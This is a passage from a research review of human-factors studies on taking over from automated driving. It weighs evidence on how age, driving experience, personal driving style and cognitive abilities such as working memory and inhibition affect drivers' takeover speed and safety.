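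The studies also differ in their comparison groups. Under Gold's formula, drivers are fastest at about age 46, so an experiment comparing people in their twenties and seventies may find no difference because both groups are slower than the middle-aged. Clark's younger drivers were mostly undergraduates, while those in the 2024 experiment were in their thirties, so the older drivers in 2024 were compared with a faster group. The choice of comparison group can't fully explain the results either, because Molnar's younger drivers were about the same age as those in the 2024 experiment, yet Molnar found no difference between younger and older drivers.

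Bad weather also makes takeovers harder, because drivers can't see as far. In a simulator experiment reported in *Investigating Older Drivers’ Takeover Performance and Requirements* (Li, 2019), older drivers took over less well, and adverse weather, especially snow and fog, also worsened takeovers. Looking up early helps less when fog still hides the obstacle, so good monitoring habits should protect older drivers less in fog than on a clear day.

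*Takeover performance of older drivers in automated driving* (Gasne, Paire-Ficout and colleagues, 2022) reviews 14 studies from the previous decade, all on simulated conditional automation. Five found that older adults took over more slowly and less well than younger ones. Most of the 14 found that older drivers were generally slower, but the results on quality conflicted. According to the review, older drivers' performance depends on factors including side tasks, speed, the amount of notice and the length of the automated drive.

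Five of the 14 studies found older drivers significantly worse, which looks more like a real effect that small studies often miss than like no effect. Suppose age slows takeovers by half a standard deviation, a medium effect. A study with 18 people in each group, about the size of Clark's, would detect this only about 30% of the time, so 14 such studies would produce around four significant results. If age had no effect, fewer than one of the 14 would be expected to find older drivers significantly worse on any given measure. This calculation is rough because the studies differ in size and most test several measures, which makes chance findings more likely.

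### Does caution make up for slowness?

Many researchers attribute the good results to compensation. They argue that older drivers process information more slowly but make up for it by watching the road more, choosing lighter tasks, braking sooner or driving more slowly. This explanation is plausible, but it can fit almost any result, because poor performance can be explained as a failure to compensate.

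Researchers can test whether drivers compensate for slow processing by preventing them from compensating. They could measure each driver's processing speed on a separate test, then have the same people take over in two conditions, one where they may look up from a non-driving task and put it down when they like, and one where they can't. If the drivers with the slowest processing compensate, they should look up most often in the free condition and take over about as well as everyone else, but fall behind in the restricted condition. If they take over as well as everyone else in both conditions, slow processing doesn't matter much for takeovers. If they do badly in both, they aren't compensating, or not enough.

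Existing experiments cover parts of this. Li and colleagues tested the same people with and without their eyes on the road, and the older drivers did worse than the younger ones only when they had to look away, as compensation predicts. But the researchers assigned both conditions, so drivers couldn't choose how cautious to be, and the study compared age groups rather than people who process information slowly and quickly. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving*, did test the mental abilities of 35 young and 35 elderly drivers, which is the kind of measurement a proper test would need.

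Li and colleagues also argue that the older drivers' extra time made up for their slowness, because the two age groups had practically the same minimum time to collision overall (p = 0.99). But the older drivers' minimum was about 1.4 seconds longer than the younger drivers' after monitoring, and about 1.5 seconds shorter after reading. This reversal was only just significant (p = 0.048), so it needs replicating. If it is real, the older drivers' caution more than made up for their slowness after monitoring but did not fully make up for it after reading.

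Hard braking is another weak point in the argument, because it can be a sign of caution or of lateness. A cautious driver brakes early and has room to spare, while a driver who understands the situation late has to brake hard because little room is left. Older drivers in Körber's study kept longer times to collision, which looks like caution, although hard braking can itself lengthen them. Older drivers in Clark's study sensibly slowed down for roadworks, but those who had been busiest with other things tended to brake hardest (p = 0.10). In the 2024 experiment, strong braking or swerving was associated with slow takeovers, which looks more like lateness.

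Compensation should also fail when drivers don't have enough time for it. The next table shows the constant deceleration needed to stop a car travelling at 110 km/h before it reaches a stationary obstacle. It uses the average takeover times from Li's experiment for drivers who had been reading.

| Time budget | Younger driver (3.10 s) | Older driver (4.47 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 0.9 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
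| 8 s | 3.1 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² |
| 6 s | 5.3 m/s² | 10.0 m/s² |

With 20 seconds, the older driver's delay of 1.37 seconds makes almost no difference. With 8 seconds, the older driver can make up for it by braking somewhat harder. With 6 seconds, stopping in time would take more grip than ordinary tyres have on a dry road, so the older driver would have to steer around the obstacle instead. Real drivers would hurry if they saw they had only 6 seconds, so the table probably exaggerates the difference. But it shows how two groups can take over equally safely in an experiment that allows plenty of time, yet differ greatly in safety in an emergency.

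Slowing down is also a poor remedy when a lorry is close behind. People can compensate only for weaknesses they know about. Liang, Antin and colleagues interviewed 35 older people whose cars had at least two assistance features. The interviewees valued the safety benefits, but awareness of their own decline had not been a major reason for buying the car.

### Older people with assisted cars

Surveys of the general public usually find that older people are less interested in automation than younger people, less willing to pay for it and more worried about riding in automated cars. However, many respondents have never used the technology.

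Liang, Antin and colleagues gave 18 drivers aged 70 to 79 in Virginia the use of cars with adaptive cruise control and a lane-keeping system for six weeks. After a lesson in the parked car and a training drive, the drivers could use the car as they would their own. The lane-keeping system steered the car back when it drifted, whereas a typical Level 2 system keeps the car centred continuously, so the results bear only indirectly on partial automation.

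The drivers became more comfortable with the cars. When asked afterwards to describe their first impressions in one word, 10 of the 18 chose a negative word such as "confused", but 14 chose a positive word for how they felt at the end. They also reported that their confidence in the features had grown, although their weekly ratings of trust hardly changed. Half liked the blind spot alert best, and seven liked lane keeping least, more than chose any other feature. They complained of false alerts and of trouble on motorway exits and in roadworks. On this evidence, older drivers prefer systems that inform them over systems that act for them.

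Not all of them were timid. One participant tried to find out whether the car would drive to a hardware store without hands on the wheel. (It wouldn't.)

In 61% of their answers in the weekly interviews, participants said they had used adaptive cruise control at least about half the time. However, it was on in only 34 of the 528 recorded trips that Liang, Antin and colleagues later analysed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the analysis may not have covered every trip and participants may have been thinking of longer journeys. But a gap this large is a reason to distrust surveys that ask older owners how often they use a system.

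On the trips with adaptive cruise control, drivers accelerated hard less often, but their lane control was worse. They may have paid less attention to steering once the car managed the speed, or the difference may reflect the roads on which they chose to use the system. With only 34 trips, it is probably not possible to separate the two explanations. The analysis covered how the cars moved and how much people drove, but not where the drivers looked, so it doesn't show whether they kept monitoring.

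The best evidence on how older drivers monitor driver assistance still comes from simulators. In the 2024 experiment, older drivers spent a smaller share of their looking time on side tasks than younger drivers did. In Clark's study, older drivers looked away from the road less often than younger ones, although each glance away lasted about as long. Both results suggest that older drivers supervise the system more conscientiously, at least when an experimenter is present.

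Larger surveys can miss changes in how older drivers use assistance over time. AAA Foundation's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Older Drivers* (2021) drew on a study of 2,374 older drivers, of whom nearly 900 (38%) replaced their car within three years. Only those who had changed cars answered the second questionnaire about technology, so the survey couldn't show whether people who kept the same car came to rely on its assistance more as they got used to it or as their own abilities declined.

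### Who takes part

The older people in these experiments are probably fitter than older drivers in general. Clark recruited some from a volunteer organisation and others from a university's pool of research participants, and screened out people prone to motion sickness. Li and colleagues found many of theirs through an older drivers' group. People with early dementia, poor eyesight or severe arthritis are less likely to join such a group or volunteer for a simulator experiment.

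This selection probably makes the age difference look smaller than it is, because some older people who still drive would do worse than the volunteers. The right comparison is with these drivers rather than with everyone over 70, since people with serious impairments often stop driving.

The "older" drivers in these studies also span a wide age range. Their average age was 65.5 in the 2024 experiment, and the oldest participants in both Clark's and Li's were 81. *Should older people be considered a homogeneous group* (2021) studied 39 older drivers using conditional automation and found that those aged 60 to 69 did better than those aged 70 or over. Results from a group mostly in their sixties are therefore weak evidence of how an 85-year-old would do. Li and colleagues also found that older drivers varied more than younger ones after reading, so even a good estimate for the average 75-year-old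 would be a poor guide to the slowest.

One of the main attractions of driver assistance for older people is that it could let them drive for longer. If it does, more of its users will have impairments that would once have made them stop driving. Researchers have only begun to study this group. *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) compared the facial expressions of older adults with and without cognitive impairment at the moment of a takeover request, a first step towards linking emotional responses to how well these drivers take over.

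## Driving experience, novice drivers and personal driving style

Unlike many older drivers, new drivers usually have good eyesight and reactions but little practice at reading traffic. Researchers often call them novices, and use the same word for people who have driven for decades but never used driver assistance.

### Two kinds of novice

Driving experience is distinct from experience with an assistance system. A novice driver may not realise that a car closing on a slow lorry is about to pull out. An experienced driver who is new to the system may recognise this but not know that the system can miss a stationary car. Authors sometimes treat the two kinds of experience as one. The introduction to *Highly automated driving* calls experience the only personal characteristic with consistent effects on takeovers, and counts both general driving practice and familiarity with assistance systems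 as experience.

Combining driving experience and experience with assistance systems can hide opposite effects. In Naujoks's road study, drivers who already knew such systems did more side tasks when the automation was on. *The Influence of Driving Experience on Distraction Engagement in Automated Vehicles* (He and Donmez, 2019) found that, in a simulator, people new to driving did more. Drivers may therefore supervise the automation less closely as they get used to it, but more closely as they gain driving experience. If so, a new driver who has owned an assisted car for a year could supervise it less closely than either a new driver unfamiliar with the system or an experienced driver new to it.

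Researchers also disagree about who counts as a new driver. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, reports that the most common cut-off is two years of driving and that researchers rarely justify this choice. One study it describes compared beginners who had driven alone for an average of 24 hours with instructors who had taught for more than nine years. Such a large difference in experience makes an effect easier to find, but we learn little from it about drivers in their third year.

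### What new drivers may not know

Suppose an assisted car is following four others along a country road when a slow tractor comes into view on a bend. An experienced driver expects the cars to brake one after another, from the first back to their own. A new driver may see the tractor but not realize it matters until the brake lights directly ahead come on.

Limited knowledge of hazards could make takeovers worse, because a driver who doesn't know where to look after a takeover request needs longer to understand the scene and may then brake or swerve harder. It could also lead to overreliance, because a driver who doesn't recognise a situation as risky has no obvious reason to watch it. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the driver comes to believe that looking away is safe.

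Some evidence links driving experience to how drivers take over. *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers* (Wright, Samuel and colleagues, 2016) reports that finding for the return to manual control from Level 3 automation. Earlier work by Samuel found that younger drivers busy with another task needed at least 8 seconds to become as aware of the situation as drivers who had been in control throughout. *Understanding take-over performance of high crash risk drivers during conditionally automated driving* compares drivers with a high and a lower risk of crashing, and attributes differences in their takeovers to weaker hazard perception in the high-risk group. However, drivers can have a high crash risk for reasons other than inexperience.

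The tractor scene comes from He, DeGuzman and Donmez's experiment on partial automation, *Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles*. They put 16 new and 16 experienced drivers through four situations in which an attentive person could predict what other traffic would do. They checked whether each driver acted or got ready to act before the event, for example by moving a foot to the brake or holding a finger over the button that switched the automation off. The odds that an experienced driver did so were 2.9 times those for a new driver (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 7.3). Drivers did so in 38 of the 128 cases overall, which together with the odds ratio implies roughly 40% of cases for experienced drivers and 20% for new ones.

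Experienced drivers spent only 8 percentage points more of their time looking at the warning signs, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.07). They seem to have got more out of what they saw, as one would expect if the two groups differed mainly in knowledge. However, when He and colleagues counted only actions, not preparations, the groups did not differ significantly. The automation could also handle all four situations, so the new drivers' lack of preparation had no consequences.

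### Takeovers by new and experienced drivers

The clearest comparison of new and experienced drivers in conditional automation is *Are novice drivers competent to take over control* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which tested 24 of each in a simulator with time budgets of 5 and 7 seconds. The groups did not differ significantly in takeover time or minimum time to collision, but the new drivers were much less stable in the manoeuvre that followed, mainly in their control of speed rather than steering.

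New drivers could still be somewhat slower, because an experiment with 24 people per group has only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

Experience stopped helping when drivers had a visual task. The task made experienced drivers much less stable but hardly affected new drivers, who were already unstable, so the two groups ended up alike. This makes sense if experienced drivers' advantage comes from knowing what to look for, since they can't use that knowledge while looking at a screen. The result seems to conflict with the faster recovery that Wright and colleagues reported, though 5 to 7 seconds may have been too short for experienced drivers to catch up. It is bad news for conditional automation, which is meant to let drivers look away from the road.

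In a more recent simulator experiment, *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover*, Dai, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 26 new and 25 experienced drivers and found that the experienced ones strayed less from their lane and swerved less sharply. Chen's team had found little difference in steering. The emergencies may have called for different manoeuvres, so that inexperience affected pedal use in one experiment and steering in the other. Both teams agree that experienced drivers handle the car more smoothly.

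Accounts of a third study disagree about whether experience affects takeover speed. Neng Zhang and others at RMIT University in Australia published *Is driving experience all that matters?* in 2023. *Highly automated driving* cites it, along with Chen's study, for the claim that new and experienced drivers take over equally quickly. But in RMIT University's *Driverless cars are no place to relax, new study shows*, Zhang says that drivers who had driven less than 20,000 km responded "more slowly and less effectively". The team's submission on Australia's planned law for Level 3 cars, *Response from Semi-Automated Vehicle Research Team* (Robinson, Fard and colleagues, 2024), also calls 20,000 km of driving the main determinant of a "rapid and safe" takeover. The researchers' own account of their result deserves more weight than a later citation, so the common summary that experience improves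 the quality of a takeover but not its speed rests mostly on Chen's 48 drivers.

The RMIT team also found that distance driven mattered more than years since getting a licence, and the result for annual mileage in *Highly automated driving* is consistent with this. The finding is plausible, since holding a licence without driving gives no practice. Robinson and colleagues recommend that people ideally drive 20,000 km before using Level 3, although they would prefer that Australia ban non-driving tasks at the wheel.

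Someone who drives 5,000 km a year would need four years, twice the usual cut-off for a novice, to reach 20,000 km. Skill presumably grows gradually, so we should not read 20,000 km as the point at which drivers become safe. A new driver who covers that distance with lane centring and adaptive cruise control switched on has also done much less steering and braking than the drivers in these studies, and may have learned less about hazards.

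### Do new drivers rely on the system too much?

The experiment by He and Donmez is the most direct evidence here that new drivers supervise partial automation less closely. New drivers had held a licence for under three years and driven less than 10,000 km in the past year. Experienced drivers had held one for at least eight years and driven more than 20,000 km in that year. Half of each group had a touchscreen task that imitated searching for a song, which they could start or ignore as they liked. The table gives the average taps per minute implied by the researchers' statistical model.

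| | Manual driving | Partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| New drivers | 9 | 21 |
| Experienced drivers | 10 | 13 |

New and experienced drivers hardly differed in how much they tapped the screen during manual driving, but with the automation on, new drivers tapped 58% more (95% confidence interval 7% to 133%). New drivers also looked at the screen for longer at a time in both modes, and the gap was wider with automation. Across both modes, experienced drivers glanced at the screen more often but had 62% fewer glances of over two seconds, the kind most associated with crashes in manual driving. Drivers seem to learn to take many short looks, which is a sensible way to share attention between the screen and the road.

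The evidence is limited. Only eight novice drivers had both the automation and the screen task, and they varied more than any other group, so a few of them may account for much of the difference. They were aged 18 to 27 and the eight experienced drivers in the comparison were 28 to 58, so age as well as experience could explain the result. The manual and automated drives involved different people and took place about four months apart. The researchers also promised participants a bonus that depended partly on the screen task, which gave them an incentive to do it.

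The 32 people who drove with automation in this experiment are the same ones whom He and colleagues tested on anticipation, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The new drivers' more frequent tapping does not necessarily mean that they trusted the automation more. They reported more complacency towards everyday automated devices such as cash machines, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the car's system. If holding a steady speed takes effort for a beginner, the automation may have freed up more of the new drivers' attention for the screen. He and Donmez describe an earlier simulator study by Young and Stanton in which adaptive cruise control improved performance on a side task most among people who had never driven.

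In another experiment by He and colleagues, where the car had a display of surrounding traffic, experienced drivers instead took more long glances at the side task than new drivers did, yet they still kept safer gaps to other vehicles. Looking away is probably less dangerous for someone who can tell when it is safe. This is a reason not to judge overreliance from glances alone, and the experiment on taps and glances reported no driving outcome to compare them with.

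The case is even weaker for teenagers. The youngest new drivers in He and Donmez's automated group were 18, which leaves out the 16- and 17-year-olds who can hold a licence in many places. The idea that newly licensed drivers overrely on assistance is plausible, as is the mechanism, but eight people in a simulator can't establish it.

### Practice with the system

Experience with automation seems to have a clearer effect on how quickly drivers take over. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) covers 304 takeovers by 104 people. Those who had been through such transitions before and knew automated vehicles were less likely to react dangerously late. Familiarity also made takeovers feel less demanding when drivers chose to take over, but not significantly so when the system required them to. In earlier experiments,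 drivers were also faster on their second takeover.

Muslim, Itoh and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance*, studied a traffic jam chauffeur, which is conditional automation for slow motorway traffic. Their 40 drivers sat in a simulator at 60 km/h until the car caught up with a queue moving at 20 km/h, while the next lane stayed clear. Each driver met four versions of the system:

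- One stayed in the slow lane and left any decision to the driver.
- Another suggested that the driver take over and change lanes.
- A third offered to change lanes itself if the driver agreed.
- The last announced that it would change lanes in six seconds unless the driver cancelled.

With the version that made no suggestion, 34 of the 40 drivers took over and changed lanes anyway. With the last version, which changed lanes automatically, about 40% cancelled the lane change. The type of first response depended more on the version than on the driver.

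The study is more useful on practice with automated driving than on driving experience. Muslim's team split the sample at age 45 and treated the younger group as less experienced, though it included people who had been driving for up to 24 years. The results therefore can't be used as evidence about new drivers. People who had used automated driving in the previous three months reacted faster. Younger men without this practice were the slowest group, averaging 10.8 seconds with the version that gave no help. Older women with practice were the fastest, averaging 4.7 seconds with the version that suggested taking over.

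Each of those groups had five people, and the statistics are partly inconsistent. An overall test found strong effects of gender, of age and experience together, and of practice, but follow-up comparisons found no clear difference for any of these on its own. The researchers also did not decide which drivers had practised, so those who had may have differed in other ways, such as an interest in cars. No crash was imminent, so taking ten seconds to decide whether to leave a slow lane may not be a fault.

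Training experiments avoid the problem that drivers normally choose whether to practise. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 novice drivers who had been licensed for no more than a year, had driven under 5,000 km in the past year and had never used driver assistance. One group learned only how to operate the system. A second also learned about its limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibility. A third learned all of this and also practised takeovers.

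Both fuller courses made people look back at the road and react sooner. The course with practice also led to smoother steering and fewer long glances away from the road. Trust did not differ between the groups, so people probably improved because they knew what to do, not because they had become warier. New drivers are therefore bad at takeovers at least partly because they are unfamiliar with the system, and a short course can reduce that unfamiliarity. There was no group of experienced drivers for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gap between new and experienced drivers remained.

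Licensing bodies may eventually test these skills. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues asked eight professional driving assessors to think aloud while they supervised an apparently automated car in real traffic jams and responded to its takeover requests. The researchers wanted to help write guidelines for judging competence at Level 3. All eight assessors drive more than 20,000 km a year, so their comments show what experts attend to, and learners may have quite different difficulties.

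### Does a person's driving style carry over?

Two people with the same experience can drive very differently. One may keep well back from the car in front and slow down early, while the other follows closely and rarely brakes. *Once a driver, always a driver* (de Winter, Verschoor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether habits like these predict how people behave after a takeover request.

The participants, 38 Porsche employees (23 men and 15 women), first drove a simulated electric Porsche by hand in three sessions. On a motorway, they followed a car at about 130 km/h and changed lanes when it did to overtake slow lorries. On a rural road, they followed another car at about 100 km/h past busy junctions. Then they drove seven laps of a course with sharp bends and narrow stretches. The researchers measured following distance, how soon drivers started lane changes, how long the changes took,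 and speed on the course.

The takeover session usually came on a later day. The car drove itself at 130 km/h while the participant watched a comedy series, then signalled them to take over because roadworks blocked the lane. Each participant did this six times, with 5, 7 or 20 seconds' notice and the next lane either clear or occupied by a car coming up behind. The researchers put all six takeovers on a common scale and averaged them into one score per person for each measure.

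They used rank correlations (ρ), which compare the order of drivers on two measures and range from −1 to 1. They then repeated the calculation with driving experience held constant, using a questionnaire score.

| Habit in manual driving | Behaviour after the takeover request | ρ | ρ with experience held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following distance, motorway | Minimum speed | −0.31 | −0.43 |
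| Following distance, rural road | Minimum speed | −0.45 | −0.54 |
| Following distance, motorway | Minimum time to collision | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Following distance, rural road | Minimum time to collision | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Duration of a lane change | Duration of a lane change | 0.66 | 0.48 |

People who kept their distance in manual driving slowed down more after a takeover request and left a larger margin before the roadworks. Driving experience doesn't explain this, because the correlations stayed the same or grew when the researchers controlled for it. Experience does explain part of the similarity between how people changed lanes in manual driving and after a takeover request. More experienced drivers changed lanes more gradually in both situations, probably because they could handle a car with sensitive steering without jerking it.

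The link with braking was similar whether drivers had 5, 7 or 20 seconds to take over (ρ of −0.44, −0.48 and −0.45). It also fits the stable braking habits that Radlmayr found. Self-described driving style did not predict those habits, but the Porsche study suggests that following distance, which a car can measure, would have predicted them better.

Driving style predicts what a driver will do in a takeover more readily than whether it will be safe. Braking more doesn't always make a takeover better, because a driver who slows sharply on a motorway may surprise the traffic behind. Some participants stopped completely, but mostly when they had little notice and a car was in their blind spot, which made stopping reasonable. de Winter and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which Chen's team expected eight "aggressive" drivers to brake harder in takeovers than 12 "regular" ones, but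 found that they braked less severely.

### Why reaction time did not follow

Hands-on-wheel time, measured from the request to the first movement of the steering wheel, did not correlate strongly with any of the other measures. The researchers think that grabbing the wheel is mostly a reflex, whereas following distance is a choice, so there is no particular reason for the two to correlate. Careful and impatient drivers both reach for the wheel when an alarm sounds, but they differ in what they do next.

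They also point out that single reaction times are unreliable, which weakens any correlation, but this is probably only part of the explanation. If hands-on-wheel time is as inconsistent as the takeover times in Radlmayr's experiments (an intraclass correlation of 0.18), then 57% of the variation in an average of six measurements would still reflect stable differences between people. A true correlation of 0.60 would shrink to about 0.45, still large enough to notice. So the true correlation between reaction time and driving style is probably weak.

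Because lane changes and braking carry over from manual driving to takeovers, de Winter's team argue that a takeover is largely ordinary manual driving and that much takeover research repeats earlier findings on manual driving. This is convincing for the manoeuvre, but less so for the seconds before it, when a driver has to put down a phone and work out what is happening, because manual driving has no exact equivalent.

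### How far the Porsche results reach

With about 36 people, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.68 to −0.14 for the correlation of −0.45, and about 0.42 to 0.81 for the correlation of 0.66. Even if the estimate is exact, a correlation of 0.45 is of limited use for predicting how one driver will behave. Of the people who follow at more than the typical distance, about 65% would also brake more than the typical driver after a takeover request, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. That may be enough for the researchers' suggestion that a car could slow down in advance for people who are likely to brake anyway, because a wrong guess matters little, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who may use the system.

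Half the participants were 20 or younger and none was over 40, so the results may not hold for older drivers, whose braking may reflect slower processing as well as habit. All worked for a sports car maker. Mixing near-beginners with very experienced drivers also probably strengthened the correlation for lane changes, as its fall from 0.66 to 0.48 suggests. Everyone used the same simulator for both halves of the study, typically a day apart, so some of the consistency may reflect how each person handled that simulator that week.

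The study also does not show how drivers supervise the system, because the researchers told participants to watch the comedy and not to check on the car, and an experimenter followed them by camera to make sure they complied. A person who keeps a long gap to the car in front might also look up more often when the system is driving, but this experiment could not test that.

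## Working memory, attention and other cognitive abilities

Following distance helps predict how hard a driver will brake after a takeover request, but whether the driver avoids a crash may depend more on how much they can take in and work out in a few seconds. A few research teams have given drivers psychological tests of some of the abilities this might require, then put the same drivers through a takeover.

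### The abilities and their tests

Suppose a driver is reading when the car signals them to take over because a stopped vehicle is blocking the lane. They need task switching to stop reading and attend to the driving. If a car they saw in the mirror moves into the blind spot, they need working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, to remember that it is there. Inhibition could stop them from swerving before they have checked the next lane. Visual tracking helps them follow several moving cars at once, and visuomanual coordination, the matching of hand movements to what the eyes see, helps them steer.

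| Ability | Test | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial working memory | Corsi blocks | Watches squares light up on a grid and repeats the sequence, which gets longer after each success |
| Updating of working memory | N-back | Watches a stream of letters or colours and responds when one matches the one shown N steps earlier |
| Inhibition of a response | Stop-signal | Presses a key to match an arrow, but must hold back if the arrow turns red |
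| Inhibition of distractions | Flanker | Reports the direction of the middle arrow in a row of five |
| Task switching | Trail making | Joins numbered dots, then alternates between numbers and letters (1, A, 2, B) |
| Visual tracking | Multiple object tracking | Follows four of eight moving balls |
| Visuomanual coordination | Ball following | Keeps a mouse cursor on a ball that bounces around the screen |

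Most of the scores are simple counts or times. The stop-signal test is less direct, because researchers can't time a key press that doesn't happen. Instead, they vary how late the arrow turns red and estimate the person's stopping time from how often that person withholds the key press.

Researchers also use the N-back to keep drivers busy. Goodridge, Gonçalves and Arabian (2026) do this in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, and note that results from earlier experiments conflict on whether mental load makes takeovers worse.

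These cognitive abilities overlap. Burgoyne and Engle (2020) discuss a test in which people must look away from a flickering symbol. People who do well on it tend to have a high working memory capacity, even though the test requires almost no memory. Burgoyne and Engle argue that both depend on attention control, the ability to keep attention on a goal and resist distraction. If so, drivers with good working memory should usually be good at inhibition too.

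Research on manual driving gave good reason to expect these abilities to matter. *The Effect of Driver Cognitive Abilities and Distractions in Situation Awareness* (2016) lists working memory, the ability to share time between tasks, and spatial and perceptual skill as the main abilities behind situation awareness. Other researchers have linked poor visual tracking to a higher risk of crashing.

### Multitasking and simple reactions

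Körber, Weißgerber and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction of take-over time in highly automated driving by two psychometric tests*, compared multitasking with simple reaction speed. For three minutes, 23 people watched for a red dot on one screen while searching for a letter X on another. Each person's score was the sum of their reaction times on the two tasks. In a separate test, they pressed a key as soon as a letter appeared.

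The same people then spent about 38 minutes in a simulated automated car at 80 km/h, doing a visual search task that paid 10 cents per solution. Five times, a crashed or broken-down car blocked their lane. It came into view 10 seconds before they would have reached it, but the automated car issued its takeover request only 3 seconds before.

Multitasking scores predicted takeover time in the first two of five takeovers. Drivers who were one standard deviation (1.09 seconds) slower on the multitasking test took over about 0.66 seconds later in the first takeover and 0.83 seconds later in the second. In the last three, the relationship was weaker and no longer significant. Simple reaction time did not predict takeover time in any of the five.

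The gaze data suggest why multitasking ability mattered. Weak multitaskers looked more at the side task and less at the road, most clearly in the second takeover (correlations of 0.54 and −0.54). Anyone who looked up could see the obstacle up to seven seconds before the alarm, and some drivers took over before it sounded. The experiment therefore measured both how well drivers noticed trouble unprompted and how they responded to an alarm, which makes it more relevant to partial automation than most takeover studies.

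Drivers' simple reaction times had a standard deviation of only 0.03 seconds, which is too small to explain why their takeover times differed by whole seconds.

Körber and colleagues suggest that most drivers learned to cope after two takeovers, while the worst quarter of multitaskers continued to do worse. But that quarter was about six people, and the overall difference between the quarters was not significant (p = 0.09). With only 23 drivers in the study, even the weaker link between multitasking ability and takeover performance after the second takeover could be due to chance. If it is real, ability matters most when a takeover is unfamiliar, as it would be for most owners of a car that rarely requires one.

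### Flexibility with a side task, memory without one

Peng and colleagues tested separate cognitive abilities in their 35 young and 35 older drivers. They measured working memory with the N-back task and inhibition with the Simon task, in which a coloured circle may appear on the opposite side from the correct button. To measure task switching, they had drivers judge a digit as odd or even, or as above or below five, depending on the outline around it.

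In the simulator, a lead car changed lanes and revealed a stationary truck 100 metres ahead. At 25 metres a second, drivers would reach the truck in 4 seconds, and the next lane had a car every 50 metres. Each driver took over both with and without a side task, in which they listened to letters and pressed a button when they heard a particular one.

When drivers had a side task, those who switched tasks more easily steered more steadily after the takeover request (an absolute correlation of 0.29). When they had no side task, those with more accurate working memory steered more steadily (0.26). Peng and colleagues explain that a busy driver has to switch tasks quickly, while any driver has to update information about speed and position. Inhibition was unrelated to steering, and none of the abilities was related to time to collision.

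Switching may matter about equally with and without the side task. The correlation for switching was 0.22 without the task, which just missed significance but hardly differs from the 0.29 found with it.

Age is a bigger problem, because Peng and colleagues pooled young and older drivers, and the older drivers both scored lower on the tests and steered less steadily. Given the size of those differences, age alone would produce a correlation of about 0.19 between steering and accuracy on the hardest N-back, and about 0.12 between steering and the time lost in switching. The researchers combined several results into each score they correlated, so these estimates don't match their analysis exactly, but age could explain much of the link with memory.

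The study also tested 20 correlations between five ability scores and two driving measures in two conditions. About one would be significant by chance alone, and two were. The result for inhibition is also weak evidence, because nearly everyone did well on the Simon task, so it couldn't separate good from poor performers.

### 113 drivers and one difficult takeover

*Highly automated driving*, published by Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues in December 2025, is by far the largest of these studies. It analysed 113 drivers aged 20 to 60, each of whom faced one critical takeover. The researchers excluded five others because of technical problems or because they swerved into the emergency lane, lost control or never responded, so some of the worst takeovers are missing from the analysis.

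The simulated car drove at 110 km/h in the right-hand lane while the driver read a scrolling text on a side screen for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle in front moved left, revealing a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead, and the car issued a takeover request. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane. The first was visible in the mirror until it entered the blind spot 3 seconds after the request, so drivers had 5 seconds from the end of the text to notice it.

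Sixty-three drivers avoided a collision. Of these, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and moved left, behind both cars, and 22 merged between the two cars. The other 50 drivers collided, mainly with the first fast car.

The researchers had 15 measures for each driver: 12 scores from nine tests, plus age, annual mileage and years since getting a licence. The tests included all those in the table above, a planning puzzle and a game of steering a ball away from others. Each statistical model combined some or all of the measures into one weighted score and converted it into a probability of success. The researchers tried all 32,767 possible combinations and chose a model with five measures.

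The next table shows what the chosen model implies if a driver with the average chance of success, 56%, scored one standard deviation better on a single measure.

| Measure | One standard deviation | Change in odds of success | New chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi blocks | 2 squares | +56% | 66% |
| Ball following | 8.9 percentage points of time on the ball | +42% | 64% |
| Annual mileage | 17,584 km | +24% | 61% |
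| Flanker accuracy | 2.8 percentage points | −30% | 47% |
| Stop-signal | 39 milliseconds faster | −34% | 45% |

Schnebelen and colleagues describe the changes in the third column as changes in probability, but in this kind of model they are changes in odds. The changes in probability are therefore smaller than they appear.

Spatial working memory was the strongest predictor. The researchers think it helped drivers build a picture of the traffic in those 5 seconds. Successful drivers did better when asked, just after the drive, to mark on a diagram the vehicles they had seen (p = 0.04), although a crash could have affected what people remembered. Another experiment supports the same idea. He and Li (2025), in *The Effects of Working Memory Capacity on Situation Awareness During Takeover*, tested 26 drivers after 25 minutes of automation. Those with a higher working memory capacity were more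 aware of the situation and scanned more of the scene.

Task switching and visual tracking were not selected for the model. The text stopped before the request, so drivers had less need to switch quickly, which may explain why this result differs from Peng's. In the tracking test, people know from the start which balls to follow, whereas a driver who has been reading must first work out which cars matter.

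### Why would better inhibition lead to collisions?

Drivers who were better at resisting distractions and stopping themselves crashed more. This is surprising because most of the crashes came from moving into the path of an overtaking car, the kind of impulsive action that good inhibition should prevent. The opposite effects of inhibition and working memory are also surprising, since people who are good at one are usually good at the other.

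Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that drivers with strong inhibition ignored the traffic so they could read. When the text ended, they may have been slow to look away from the screen, as some drivers were in an earlier experiment with a similar emergency. They may then have concentrated on the obstacle ahead without checking the mirrors. In Peng's experiment, the side task was spoken and drivers took over more than once, so they had less reason to ignore the road.

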